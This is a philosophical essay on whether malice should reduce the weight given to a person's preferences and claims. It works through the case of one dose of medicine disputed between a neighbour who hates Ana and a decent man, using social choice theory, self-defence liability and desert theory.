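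Some preferences about one's own life also depend on beliefs about others. Dworkin would exclude an ascetic's wish to consume less so that other people can have more. Chang objects that a planner who followed this rule would see the ascetic's frugality as a distortion and try to make him consume more. The planner would also ignore the satisfaction that environmentalists get from recycling and look for ways to make them recycle less. Chang proposes to count moral beliefs when they shape what someone wants for himself, and to ignore them when they concern how other people should live. This rule would count a person's wish not to see pornography in the street, but not his wish that his neighbour shouldn't read it at home. It seems better than Dworkin's rule, though many people will have both wishes and find it difficult to say which is stronger.

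Even an honest Boris might not be able to separate his malice from his other reasons for wanting the fire. Sen and Williams point out that economists derive a person's utility scale from a consistent set of choices, and that the set may no longer yield a scale once the malice is removed. If the fire is worth 10 to Boris, with 4 for the land and 6 for revenge, Ana can subtract 6. But perhaps he would enjoy the land only because it used to be hers. Then there may be no fact about how much he would want it if he didn't hate her.

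### Hostile satisfaction that costs nobody anything

The philosopher Peter Vallentyne looks for a middle position between counting hostile satisfactions in full and ignoring them. *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare* (Vallentyne 1991) distinguishes a person's *full* welfare, which comes from every source, from their *reconstructed* welfare, which is what remains after a theory has removed or repaired the suspect part.

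Two examples show why he wants to use both. Robert must play either disco or opera for Maria. He gets 60 units of welfare from hearing either, while Maria gets 60 from disco and none from opera. If he plays opera, Robert gets another 60 from making her listen to music she dislikes. Both options then have a full total of 120, so a utilitarian who takes welfare at face value would allow him to play opera, which seems unfair to Maria.

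In the second example, Maria also has a meddlesome wish that Robert should listen to opera, which raises her full welfare from opera to 70. Robert gets 120 from opera, and each would get only 60 from disco. A utilitarian who ignores suspect welfare still has to choose disco, although both would be better off with opera. If utility measures preferences, this violates the third premise of Harsanyi's theorem, that an option better for everyone is better overall.

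Vallentyne states four conditions, which he offers as a first approximation for any theory that cares about welfare. For a utilitarian, an option is "best by full welfare" if no alternative has a higher full total, and "best by reconstructed welfare" if no alternative has a higher reconstructed total. The conditions are then:

- **No Worsening.** An option is wrong if it gives someone less full welfare than he would have under *every* option that is best by reconstructed welfare. The options that pass this test form the *restricted set*.
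- **Restricted Impermissibility.** If some option in the restricted set is best by full welfare, every option that is not best by full welfare is wrong.
- **Restricted Permissibility.** Any option in the restricted set that is best by full welfare is permissible.
- **Conflict Resolution.** If no option in the restricted set is best by full welfare, an option in the set is permissible if and only if it has the highest full total within the set.

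Ana first finds the best option or options, ignoring suspect welfare. Each person's floor is the lowest full welfare they have under any of these options. She then rules out every option that puts anyone below their floor, and chooses the remaining option with the highest total full welfare.

Suppose there is dry brush around her house, clearing it costs nothing, and seven people would each get 10 from seeing the house burn.

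| Option | Ana | Seven enemies | Full total | Reconstructed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the brush | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave it | −60 | +70 | +10 | −60 |

Clearing the brush is best by reconstructed welfare, so Ana's floor is 0. Leaving the brush would put her at −60, which No Worsening rules out. That leaves only clearing it, which Conflict Resolution permits. Seven million enemies would not change the result, because their number doesn't affect her floor.

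Some people will think the floor is too rigid, since it could deny millions a huge benefit to spare one person a slight loss. Vallentyne replies that the benefit looks less impressive once we remember that it comes from malice or racism. He adds that in real life the many could nearly always compensate the few.

But compensation changes the answer. Suppose each of the seven gives up something worth 9 to him, and Ana receives benefits worth 63. If the house then burns, Ana is at +3 and each enemy is at +1, for a full total of 10. Nobody is below the floor, and no option has a higher full total, so Ana would now be *wrong* to clear the brush. It seems fine for her to accept such a deal, but strange for her to have a duty to accept it. The philosopher Will Kymlicka had raised a related doubt when he suggested that giving someone a benefit can be nice even if refusing to give it wouldn't be wrong.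 Vallentyne agrees in many cases, but not when the giver loses nothing. Even so, it is hard to see why Ana would owe her enemies the pleasure of watching her house burn just because they compensate her for it.

The procedure's result can also change when an unchosen option is removed. In another of Vallentyne's examples, three people care only about how much richer they are than the poorest of them, a preference he treats as suspect. They can split money at $60 each, at $60, $40 and $30, or at $40, $40 and $70. The equal split is best by reconstructed welfare, which here is just the money. It sets everyone's floor at 0, since nobody is richer than anybody else, and the $60, $40 and $30 split then wins with a full total of 40 against 30. Without the equal split, the $40, $40 and $70 split is best by reconstructed welfare. The third person's floor rises to 30, and the previous winner no longer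 meets it. Vallentyne thinks it reasonable for the limit on what people must sacrifice to depend on the alternatives. He may be right, but this also gives some power to whoever draws up the list of options.

More importantly, he does not say what makes welfare suspect. Each theory has to supply its own standard and its own way of reconstructing people's welfare, so he still needs something like Harsanyi's or Rawls's reason for treating Boris's hope differently from Boris's leg.

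### Boris's leg and Boris's hope

None of these arguments gives Ana a reason to put less weight on Boris's leg. They concern particular satisfactions, and Boris needs his leg as much as anyone, even though he hopes for a fire. The arguments differ on how to treat that hope and the pleasure he would get if it came true.

| View | His leg | His hope that the house burns |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | Counts in full | Has no weight, because goodwill can't require anyone to serve malice |
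| Rawls | He keeps any claim to treatment that he has under just principles | Gives him no claim to anything that would require injustice |
| Dworkin | Counts in full, as a personal preference | Has no weight, and neither do the kind wishes of Carl's friends |
| Goodin | Counts in full | Ideally filtered out, by Boris's own preferences if possible |
| Ng | Counts in full, as part of his welfare | Has no weight, but any pleasure he takes in the fire counts |
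| Vallentyne | Counts in full, and helps to set his floor | If suspect, counts only among options that leave nobody below the floor |

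## Wishes about other people's lives, and the right to decide for oneself

A town could give Ana the final word on some matters of her own instead of judging which of Boris's wishes deserve weight. Even if Boris and everyone else in town want her to have ugly walls, she chooses the paint. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) thinks society should leave choices like wall colour, or whether to sleep on one's back or belly, to the individual even if a nosy majority disagrees. He then proves that even a tiny amount of this liberty can conflict with the principle, which hardly anyone questions, that an outcome everybody prefers is better.

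### Sen's theorem

Sen considers rules that take each person's ranking of the possible outcomes and produce one ranking for society. He sets four conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every combination of rankings people might have, however odd or unpleasant.
- **Weak Pareto principle.** If everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- **Minimal liberalism.** At least two people are each *decisive* over at least one pair of outcomes. Ana is decisive over x and y if society always ranks them as she does, whatever anyone else wants.
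- **Acyclicity.** The social ranking never runs in a circle, with x above y, y above z and z above x.

The theorem is that no rule meets all four. Sen illustrates it with two people, a prude and a lewd man, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that several countries had banned as obscene. The lewd man would enjoy reading the book, but he would be even more pleased if the prude had to read it. The prude wants nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it.

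| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |

The prude and the lewd man both prefer "prude reads" to "lewd reads", so the Pareto principle ranks "prude reads" higher. The lewd man has the right to decide whether he reads the book or nobody does, and he would read it, so "lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads". The prude has the same right over his own reading and would not read it, so "nobody reads" ranks above "prude reads". The ranking is therefore circular, and whichever outcome the town picks, either the Pareto principle or one of the two rights ranks another outcome above it.

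The same thing can happen when the two rights have no outcome in common. Suppose Ana is decisive over a and b, and Boris over c and d. From best to worst, Ana ranks the outcomes d, a, b, c, and Boris ranks them b, c, d, a. Then a is above b by Ana's right, b is above c because both prefer it, c is above d by Boris's right, and d is above a because both prefer it. The example still works with more people if the others share Ana's ranking. If two people are decisive over the same pair, the problem arises whenever they disagree about it.

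### Malice in place of prudishness

Now suppose the book is a memoir that describes how Ana's brother died. Ana would find it very painful to read, and Boris wants her to read it for that reason. He would also quite like to read it himself. So he ranks the outcomes in the same order as the lewd: "Ana reads", then "Boris reads", then "nobody reads". But unlike the prude, Ana doesn't care what Boris reads. She only wants to avoid reading the book herself.

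The circle disappears because Ana does not prefer "Ana reads" to "Boris reads", so that preference is not unanimous. Under Boris's right, "Boris reads" ranks above "nobody reads", and under Ana's right, "nobody reads" ranks above "Ana reads", so Boris gets the book.

How much Boris hates Ana and how many people join him make no difference. As long as Ana cares only about her own affairs, any change that everyone prefers, or that she makes by her own right, must improve them. Other people's rights do not affect her affairs. A circle that included a unanimous preference would have to improve her affairs at one step, never worsen them at another, and still return to where it started, which is impossible. In a weighted sum, a large enough crowd can outweigh a victim, but here Ana's objection is enough to protect her.

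Ana also has no reason to give up her right for the kind of promise that might tempt the prude. The prude would gain by reading the book if the lewd left it alone in return, but Ana gains nothing if Boris leaves it alone. Boris would have to offer her something else, such as money. If reading the memoir would make her worse off by 20 and he offered a sum worth 30 to her, she might accept.

The circle returns if the hatred is mutual. The philosopher Allan Gibbard gave the example of two neighbours who each care more about spoiling the other's house than about having a nice one. Suppose each gets 3 from having his own house in a colour he likes, and 5 from seeing the other live in a colour the other hates. If they choose freely, each gets 3. Both would prefer to paint their houses in colours they hate, because each would then get 5. But each could then gain another 3 by repainting his own house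 in a colour he likes, and if both use their right to do so, each gets 3 again.

The Pareto principle looks less attractive in this case than it did with the book. The only reason to prefer two ugly houses is that each neighbour enjoys the other's misery. Harsanyi leaves malice out of the sum, so he would prefer the nice houses. Sen and Williams make a similar point about a man who doesn't want to read a book but wants even more strongly that a certain woman shouldn't read it. The stronger wish need not be morally more important, because it concerns her reading and not his. If that is right, even a unanimous preference may be a poor reason to override someone's right.

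### Rights that people can waive

The prude and the lewd could make a deal. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) objects that this is not illiberal, since two people with unusual tastes are using their freedom to make a contract. Gibbard had already built such deals into the theory. Karni explains in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* that Gibbard makes each person's rights *alienable*, and that such rights are consistent with the Pareto principle. Roughly, a person waives a right if using it would lead, through other people's rights and unanimous preferences, to something he likes no better than the option he turned down.

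If the prude insists on "nobody reads" instead of "prude reads", the lewd person can use his own right to choose "lewd reads", which the prude likes least. So the prude waives his right and reads the book. Ana keeps her right, because insisting on it leads at worst to "Boris reads", which she doesn't mind. The hostile neighbours both waive their rights and end up with ugly houses.

One problem is that this rule waives people's rights for them. A prude might refuse, out of pride, to bargain over what he reads, even if he would prefer the result. The bargain is also hard to enforce. Once the lewd has given up the book, the prude would still rather not read it, so someone would have to watch him read, which intrudes on the private life the rule is supposed to protect.

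The philosopher Isaac Levi, in an essay in Sen and Williams's collection, suggests that trust could do the work instead. In his version, both men can read the book. On the prude's scale, it is worth 4 if neither reads, 3 if only he does, 2 if only the lewd does and 1 if both do. Let p be the probability that the lewd abstains if the prude reads, and q the probability that the lewd reads if the prude abstains. Then the prude's expected values are

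reading: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

abstaining: 2q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 2q

He does better by reading if p + q is greater than 1.5, for example if he thinks both probabilities are 80%. But these beliefs are reasonable only if something connects the two men's choices, such as a promise, and Levi admits that people may have no good evidence for such beliefs. Levi also points out that beliefs about others won't change the choice of someone who prefers every outcome of one option to every outcome of the other. Ana is in this position, since any outcome in which she reads the memoir is worse for her than any in which she doesn't.

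### Discounting meddlesome preferences

The social choice theorist Julian Blau proved that Sen's paradox arises only when people have *meddlesome* preferences, which concern matters that other people have the right to decide. One could therefore discount these preferences. If the town ignores what the prude and the lewd want each other to read, there is no longer a unanimous preference for "prude reads", and the lewd gets the book. The same approach gives the hostile neighbours nice houses.

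This approach is more appealing for the neighbours than for the readers, though both groups would have preferred a different outcome. Like Dworkin's exclusion of external preferences, it would exclude a mother's hopes for her daughter as well as Boris's hopes for a fire.

Ordinary trade also involves meddlesome preferences in this broad sense. Suppose Ana would mow Boris's lawn for $20. Both prefer "she mows and he pays" to "she doesn't mow and he doesn't pay". But Ana would rather be paid without mowing, and if she isn't going to mow, Boris would rather not pay. Their rights over her labour and his money then produce the same circle as in the book example. Ana's wish for the $20 is a wish about what Boris does with his own money, and it would be absurd to discount it for that reason. The town could discount only malicious meddling, but then it would need a way to recognise malice, which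 is the problem Harsanyi had.

Sen hoped in 1970 that people would come to respect each other's personal choices, and thought this might protect liberty better than any rule. It would, but Ana needs protection while Boris still hates her. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* finds a version of the paradox in the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, and argues that restricting preferences does not easily resolve it. On this account, a person is unfree if others *could* interfere with her at will, even if they are too kind to do so. Ana would therefore not be free if she had her right only while her neighbours were tolerant.

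Comparing the strength of people's preferences doesn't solve the problem either. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) argues that Ana has a claim to decide about her private life because it is *her* life, not because she cares about it more than others do. He thinks that liberty and unanimous preference limit each other, and that how to balance them depends partly on the trade-offs people endorse. For example, a prude who believes in free reading might agree that his own wish about what the lewd reads shouldn't count. This is sensible, but it gives no general rule, and it doesn't help much if the only thing Boris endorses is Ana's misery.

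### Rights that come before preferences

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that Sen had misunderstood what rights do. On his view, rights remove some options rather than rank outcomes, and society combines people's preferences only over the options that remain. Suzumura traces a family of later theories to a few pages by Nozick. *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992) describes rights in terms of a *game form*, which specifies what each person may do and what outcome follows from each combination of actions.

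Suppose Ana wants to wear a different colour from Boris at the town fair, but she guesses wrong and they both turn up in blue. She would have preferred the outcome in which she wore green and he still wore blue. If she is decisive between those two outcomes, as Sen's definition allows, society has failed to respect her right, even though nobody stopped her from wearing green. *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* (Sugden 1985) also argues that Sen's theorem rests on a misleading account of liberty, and the criticism seems correct for cases like this one.

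But it doesn't resolve the original conflict. *Buchanan as Classical Liberal* points out that people can always exercise such rights together, but that they may all prefer a different outcome to the one that results. If the lewd reads the book and the prude doesn't, both have used their rights, but both would have preferred that the prude read it instead. Sen accepts that liberty has a *process aspect*, which is being in charge of one's own choices. But he thinks it also has an *opportunity aspect*, which is being able to get what one would choose in one's private life, and that a theory of process alone leaves this out.

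Nozick's approach also doesn't exclude hostile wishes from the choices that remain once everyone's rights are respected. Suppose a town needs a rubbish dump, and two sites are equally good except that one is next to Ana's house. If she has no right against having a dump nearby, and most people vote for that site because they dislike her, their malice determines where the dump goes. Nozick would reply that governments should make very few collective decisions, but even a small town has to make some, including where to put its rubbish.

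### What counts as one's own business

All of these answers assume that we know which matters are Ana's own. If her private sphere includes only what affects nobody else, it will contain almost nothing. Her neighbours have to look at the colour of her house, and if she sleeps on her back, she may snore and keep her husband awake.

Malice makes this worse. If Boris hates Ana enough, anything that makes her happy will make him miserable. A town that protected only choices that upset nobody would give her less freedom the more he hated her.

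So the town has to distinguish between kinds of effect. Boris has a complaint if smoke from Ana's barbecue drifts into his kitchen, but not if he is only annoyed that she is enjoying herself. One test is whether the effect would bother someone who had no opinion of Ana. The smoke would, and the sound of her laughing probably wouldn't. The test works less well if Ana paints a swastika on her wall. A Jewish neighbour's fear depends on what he thinks it shows about her, but his fear is neither malicious nor fussy. To treat it differently from Boris's annoyance, the town has to judge people's reasons for being upset, which brings back some of the filtering that rights were supposed to make unnecessary.

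People may also disagree about what an act is. Ana thinks she is painting her own house, while Boris thinks she is spoiling his street. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung proved that individual rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle when the theory lets people describe the same events in different ways.

*Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) suggests that the members of a community could settle the boundary in advance, in a constitution they all accept. If they choose well which actions to protect, conflicts with the Pareto principle should be rare and minor. This seems plausible for sleeping positions, because most people care far more about their own than about anyone else's. Because everyone must agree, Ana can also veto a constitution that leaves her unprotected. But Boris could refuse to sign unless the town got to choose the colour of everyone's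 walls. He would lose control of his own, but he might think that worthwhile if it ruined hers.

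## Whether ill will weakens a person's own claims

Ana can ignore Boris's hope that her house burns down and still count his leg in full. Some people would discount the leg as well, because they think that wanting his neighbour's house to burn gives Boris a weaker claim to the medicine than a decent man like Carl has, even if Boris stands to lose more. They could mean that Boris has lost a right that other people keep, or that he deserves to be worse off than others. Philosophers who write about self-defence have detailed theories of how someone can lose a right, and hatred plays a small part in them.

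### How a person becomes liable to harm

Suppose an engineer diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills one workman. If this is permissible, it is because five deaths are so much worse than one. The workman keeps his right to life, and many people think his family should receive compensation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) points out, someone who kills a would-be murderer in self-defence needs a different justification, because she takes one life to save one. The usual justification is that the attacker is liable, meaning that he has no right against being killed in these circumstances and so can't complain, claim compensation or fight back.

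An attacker's liability to defensive harm is limited by proportionality. In *Proportionality in Defensive Harm*, Quong (2013) imagines that Albert is about to break your finger because you won't go on a date with him. You may hurt Albert to stop him, but killing him would be disproportionate to the threat. Defensive harm can still be proportionate when it is greater than the threatened harm. For example, Quong thinks you could kill an attacker who would otherwise leave you quadriplegic.

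The harm must also be necessary. Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, describes a man who has long hated you and is chasing you around a meadow in a truck. You have an anti-tank gun. You may blow up the truck, but not if waving the gun and shouting would stop him.

The necessity requirement in self-defence can favour an option that does more total harm. McMahan argues in *The Limits of Self-Defense* that a victim should break her attacker's arm rather than do a smaller harm to a bystander. Harm to a liable person therefore counts for less, which is a little like giving him less weight when adding up the harms.

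But the discount is narrow. In an example from *Rescue and Necessity* (Joseph and Pummer 2023), Albert is trying to cut off Betty's arm while an unrelated trolley is about to cut off her legs. She can stop Albert in a way that destroys his finger, and lose her legs to the trolley, or stop him in a way that destroys his arm but also saves her legs. Joseph and Pummer think she may destroy only the finger, because Albert is not responsible for the trolley. If they are right, then even if Boris attacked Ana, he would not be obliged to lose his leg to help Carl with an unrelated illness.

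Joseph and Pummer also agree with Quong that an attacker keeps his right to be rescued. If he trips onto a trolley track while trying to kill you, and you could save three of his limbs without sacrificing anything, you must save them. They say Quong even denies that the attack reduces how much a rescuer must sacrifice for him. So Boris could try to burn down Ana's house on Monday and still have a full claim to the medicine on Tuesday, as long as refusing him would not prevent any harm.

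### Threat, responsibility and respect

Why may you blow up the truck? The driver's wickedness might seem to be the reason, so Thomson changes the story. Someone has injected the driver with a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and he is not at fault for chasing you. Thomson thinks you may still blow up the truck, which suggests that fault wasn't the reason in the original case. Nor was it that the hateful driver deserved punishment, because then you could have killed him even when you didn't need to. Her own explanation runs roughly as follows:

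- You have a right that the driver not kill you.
- Unless you kill him, he will kill you and so violate that right.
- He therefore lacks a right that you not kill him.

Thomson applies this even to a fat man who will crush you because a villain has pushed him off a cliff. Many philosophers think this goes too far. The man isn't doing anything, and it is odd to say that someone can violate a right merely by falling.

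In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) instead makes liability depend on moral responsibility. A person is liable if he is responsible for a threat of unjust harm through an action that has no objective justification, even if he is not to blame. If a careful driver's well-maintained car goes out of control and is about to kill a pedestrian, the driver is liable because he chose to drive and knew that driving carries a small risk. But if a villain has secretly wired a man's phone to a bomb, the man is not liable when he is about to press "send", because he couldn't have foreseen the danger.

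Quong agrees that responsibility is necessary for liability but thinks it isn't enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his view, people become liable by treating others as if they lacked rights that they have. The careful driver doesn't do this, so Quong thinks he is not liable. But a frightened householder might attack a harmless stranger because she mistakes him for his twin, an escaped murderer. She treats the stranger as someone she has a right to kill, so on Quong's view she is liable even if her mistake was reasonable.

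None of these accounts requires malice. The drugged driver, the careful driver and the frightened householder are each liable under at least one account, though none of them acts out of hatred.

### Four versions of Boris

Refusing Boris the medicine would usually protect nobody. Liability could matter if the medicine would make him fit enough to start a fire on Saturday, when he would otherwise be in hospital.

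If Boris only hopes for a fire, he is not going to violate Ana's rights, so Thomson's argument doesn't apply. Neither does McMahan's, because there is no threat for Boris to be responsible for. Quong's account comes closest, since Boris may well believe that Ana has no right to her house. But the account concerns how people treat others, and he hasn't done anything to her. *In defense of no one* (Bowen 2025) observes that Thomson and Quong both require a liable person to threaten somebody's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a less demanding proposal by Bowen and James Goodrich, but it still requires a liable person to pose a threat by acting impermissibly.

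If Boris has bought petrol and plans to use it on Saturday, the answer is less clear. Thomson's condition is about what he will do unless somebody stops him, which could be true days in advance, although in her own examples the danger has already begun. McMahan asks whether intending to kill someone in the future could make a person liable, and whether active preparation matters, but he settles neither question. In practice, Ana could call the police or clear the brush, so letting Boris lose a leg would almost certainly be unnecessary.

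If Boris is walking up to the house with a burning torch, all three accounts make him liable to some harm. Ana could shoot him in the leg if someone were asleep inside and nothing milder would work. If the house is empty, it is harder to say whether shooting him in the leg would be disproportionate, and his hatred may affect the answer. Thomson thinks an attacker's fault is irrelevant when your life is at stake, but she leaves open the possibility that you may kill a wicked attacker, though not an innocent one, to save your left foot. McMahan thinks that the more culpable an attacker is, the more harm he is liable to.

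Quong disagrees with McMahan. Suppose Dave and Eric each set out to commit the same kind of violent mugging, but Eric is under mild pressure from other people. Quong finds it implausible that Dave's victim may use more force than Eric's. He thinks the limit on defensive force depends on how important a right the attacker threatens. He accepts that you may use more force against a man who pushes rocks onto someone in revenge than against one who carelessly dislodges them, but on his account this would have to be because the vengeful man threatens a more important right. Either way, hatred affects how much harm an attacker is liable to but doesn't make anyone liable who wasn't already.

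Finally, suppose Boris burned down Ana's house last month but has given up and is no longer dangerous. *Proportionate Defense*, a later article by McMahan, explains that punishment responds to what someone has done, while defence is justified by the harm it will prevent. Boris may owe Ana a house, and a court may send him to prison, but refusing him medicine would not be defence, because there is no harm left to prevent.

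Carl would have the stronger claim if Boris's fire had caused the medical emergency. Suppose its smoke has left Boris and Carl each about to lose a leg, and there is still only one dose. McMahan holds that when someone has to suffer a harm, a person responsible for creating the threat is liable to suffer it, so Carl should get the dose. Boris's claim is weaker because of what he did, so Carl would still come first even if Boris had been fond of Ana and had started the fire with a careless cigarette.

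### Whether a wish could ever be enough

McMahan himself is tempted by a broader view of liability. In one of his examples, a villain is trying to shoot you with a gun you have secretly unloaded. A second villain is aiming at you from a basement window, and you can survive only by shooting the first so that his body blocks the window. The first villain is harmless, but McMahan doubts that you would wrong him by shooting him, because he too is trying to kill you.

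McMahan then varies the case gradually. The man in front of you might discover that his gun is empty and not pull the trigger. He might merely intend to kill somebody one day. He might have tried to kill you a month ago, or he might be a murderer who has served his sentence and isn't sorry. The last man has done nothing and is simply "a thoroughly nasty person". McMahan is sure that we must draw a line before him, but doesn't see a principled place to draw it.

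In the end, McMahan decides that people are liable only if they are causally responsible for a threat. He argues from a case of two careful drivers, one of whom loses control of the car and is about to kill the other. Both took the same risk, yet most people think that only the one who lost control is liable. This shows that taking a risk isn't enough for liability, but it is a weak argument about attempted murder, because neither driver did anything blameworthy. Someone who thinks that guilt makes the would-be murderer liable could accept everything McMahan says about the drivers.

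The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that supports the broader view. Five riflemen are about to execute a prisoner wrongfully. Only one has real bullets, and none of them knows which one. The prisoner has a hidden gun and can escape by shooting any one of them. It is hard to believe that he is permitted to shoot only the man with the real bullets.

Still, giving up the causal condition wouldn't make Boris liable for his hope. The riflemen are all trying to kill the prisoner, and shooting one of them would save his life. For a bare wish to be enough, people would have to lose rights because of what they want to happen, even if they would never do it, and that would include almost everyone who has been through a bitter divorce.

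### What people deserve

According to McMahan, desert differs from liability because it gives a reason to harm Boris even when the harm would prevent nothing, whereas liability gives a reason only when the harm would do some good, such as protecting someone. So desert might justify discounting harm to his leg where liability can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desert mentions philosophers who think happiness may be the greatest good but has outstanding value only when the person enjoying it deserves it.

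In a 1930 example that Bramble quotes, the philosopher W. D. Ross compares two worlds with the same totals of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In the first, the virtuous people are happy and the vicious are miserable, while in the second it is the reverse. Ross thinks very few people would hesitate to call the first world much better.

Most people probably do agree with him, but it is easy to read too much into this. Suppose each world has one good person and one bad person, and that one of them is at +10 and the other at −10. Let a be the weight of the good person's welfare and b the weight of the bad person's. Then

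good person happy: 10a − 10b

bad person happy: 10b − 10a

The world where the good person is happy has the higher total whenever a is greater than b. That would be true if the bad person's welfare counted in full and the good person's counted extra. So if Ross is right, a bad person's suffering is less bad than a good person's. But his example doesn't show that the bad person's suffering is good, or even that their welfare should count for less than its full value.

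Fred Feldman went further in his 1995 article *Adjusting Utility for Justice*. He proposed that a pleasure is worth more if the person deserves it and less if he doesn't, and that a pain is worse if he deserved better and less bad if he deserved it. The simplest formula multiplies each person's gains and losses by a number that reflects his desert. Carl's number is 1. The table shows who should get the medicine if Carl would otherwise lose a finger (a harm of 5) or a foot (a harm of 60).

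| Boris's multiplier | Adjusted harm of losing his leg | If Carl would lose a finger | If Carl would lose a foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Boris | Boris |
| 0.5 | 50 | Boris | Carl |
| 0.04 | 4 | Carl | Carl |
| −0.1 | −10 | Carl | Carl |

Halving the value of Boris's welfare does not change what Ana should do when Carl has only a finger at stake. The negative multiplier is more disturbing because it turns the loss of Boris's leg into a gain of 10. It implies that Ana should pour the medicine away rather than give it to Boris, even if Carl is well. *Against Desert Part 3*, an online essay, raises the "levelling down" objection to theories of desert, which is that they can favour making someone worse off when nobody benefits.

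Whether the multiplier can be negative depends on whether anyone can deserve to suffer. In *The Geometry of Desert* (2012), Shelly Kagan contrasts retributivists, who think some people deserve to suffer, with moderates, who think bad people deserve less happiness than good people but never deserve misery. In a thesis defending desert, Wu argues that some people can be more deserving than others even if nobody can deserve to suffer.

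In Kagan's model of desert, each person deserves a certain level of welfare, and as far as desert is concerned, it is best if he gets exactly that. Suppose Boris deserves +30, and would be at +50 with his leg and −50 without it. With the medicine he ends up 20 above what he deserves, and without it 80 below. If being too high is as bad as being too low by the same amount, he should have the medicine even though he deserves less than Carl. With these two outcomes, desert counts against treating him only if he deserves a level below zero, and moderates think nobody does.

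### The view that everyone's welfare counts in full

Pure welfarists reject these adjustments and hold that Boris's welfare matters as much as a saint's. They have to explain why most people agree with Ross. Bramble suggests that they could extend Goldstein's account of malicious pleasure. On this account, when we see a wicked person enjoying himself, we notice that something is bad, but we mistake the badness of his character for something bad about his happiness.

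This explanation is incomplete, because Ross's two worlds contain the same amount of vice. If we were only reacting to bad character, we would dislike both equally. Welfarists need to add that we can't quite imagine the worlds as Ross describes them. In real life, cruel people often become happy at someone else's expense, and their success encourages others to copy them. We may keep worrying about this even after Ross tells us that the totals are equal. That seems plausible, though someone who believes in desert could say that we are simply responding to what people deserve.

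Bramble also mentions the view that wicked people cannot really flourish, so when we object to their happiness, we are not objecting to their doing well. This might explain our feelings about a contented tyrant, but it gives Ana no reason to discount the loss of Boris's leg, because losing a leg hurts a man whether or not he was flourishing before.

### Whether character alone is enough

Even if desert matters, Boris may not deserve less for wishing harm. In *Proportionate Defense*, McMahan reports general agreement that a person must be culpable to deserve harm, and he says that how much harm someone deserves depends on the wrong they have done and how responsible they are for it. Boris has done nothing wrong, but Ross had a broader idea of virtue that included what people want as well as what they do, so he could have called Boris vicious for his hatred alone.

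Ross's idea has some merit. If one man burns down a house and another would have done the same but stays home because it is raining, it would be strange to think the rain made the second man more deserving. But the Boris who only wishes harm would not start a fire in any weather, and that restraint is as much a part of his character as his hatred.

It is also unclear why hatred should affect his claim to medicine in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples of desert include a student who deserves a high grade for good work, and someone who deserves luck after a series of misfortunes. The grade clearly fits the reason the student deserves it. Ana might fairly think that Boris deserves a rebuke for his hatred, or that he doesn't deserve her friendship, but neither has much to do with treating his leg. And if he became bitter because his house burned down, he might even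 deserve better luck than Carl.

If Ana still thinks that character should count, she has to consider all of it. Boris may be an honest worker and a patient father who hates one neighbour. To give the medicine to Carl for the sake of a finger, she would have to think that this one hatred cancels more than 95% of the value of Boris's welfare.

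## When the person deciding is the one who is hated

So far, Ana could have been any stranger with the medicine. But Boris wants to burn her house, and this might matter in three ways. She may be entitled to favour herself over other people, to count Boris for less than Carl, or only to refuse to help Boris get what he hopes for. Someone who asks "why should I help someone who wants me ruined?" could mean any of these, but Ana could refuse to help Boris start a fire and still give his leg full weight when she decides who gets the medicine.

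If Dora, a doctor Boris has never heard of, had the dose instead, she couldn't favour herself, because she would have nothing at stake. She could still refuse to help with a fire, so that refusal doesn't depend on being the target. And if hatred makes Boris less deserving, Dora should give less weight to his leg, just as Ana should. It would take a new argument to show that Ana may do so because she is the one he hates.

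### The impartial answer

Consequentialists hold that people must always do whatever has the best outcome overall. In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, Kagan (1984) describes this view as setting no limit on the sacrifices it can require and never allowing people to favour their own interests at the expense of the greater good. Ana's well-being counts, but only as much as anyone else's. If she needed the dose to save her own foot (a harm of 60), she would have to give it to Boris to save his leg (a harm of 100). Kagan admits that the view conflicts with ordinary moral intuitions.

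Even someone who accepts the impartial answer might not trust Ana to apply it. Thomas Hobbes argues in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, that nobody is fit to judge his own case. He also rules out any judge who would get more profit, honour or pleasure from one side's victory, because that gain works like a bribe. Ana isn't competing for the medicine, but she might enjoy seeing Boris lose.

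Hobbes recommends drawing lots for things that people can neither divide nor share. That would remove Ana's bias, but a coin toss between Boris and Carl has an expected harm of ½·100 + ½·5 = 52.5, while giving Boris the dose has a harm of only 5, the loss of Carl's finger. It would be better to ask Dora. If Ana has to decide alone, she can follow another of Hobbes's suggestions and imagine swapping places with the other person, so that her own passions don't affect her judgment. She might ask what she would do if Boris hated somebody else.

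### Extra weight for oneself

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, defends a permission that he calls an *agent-centred prerogative*. It lets each person give her own interests up to M times the weight of anyone else's. Ana may do what she prefers unless some alternative is better overall and

net loss to others > M × net loss to her

Here the loss to others is what they lose if she does as she prefers, and her own loss is what she would give up by choosing the alternative. Suppose M is 2. If she needs the dose to save her foot, she may keep it, because 100 is less than 2 × 60. If she would lose only a finger, she must give it to Boris, because 100 is more than 2 × 5. She is always free to give it to him.

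Scheffler defends the permission on the grounds that people need room to live by their own values, and can't do so if they can never give their own projects more weight than those projects' impersonal worth. *The Centrality of One's Own Life* (White, 2017) explores a similar justification based on autonomy. Neither justification depends on Boris's attitude, because Ana has her own life to lead whether or not her neighbours hate her, so she could keep the dose from Carl on the same terms.

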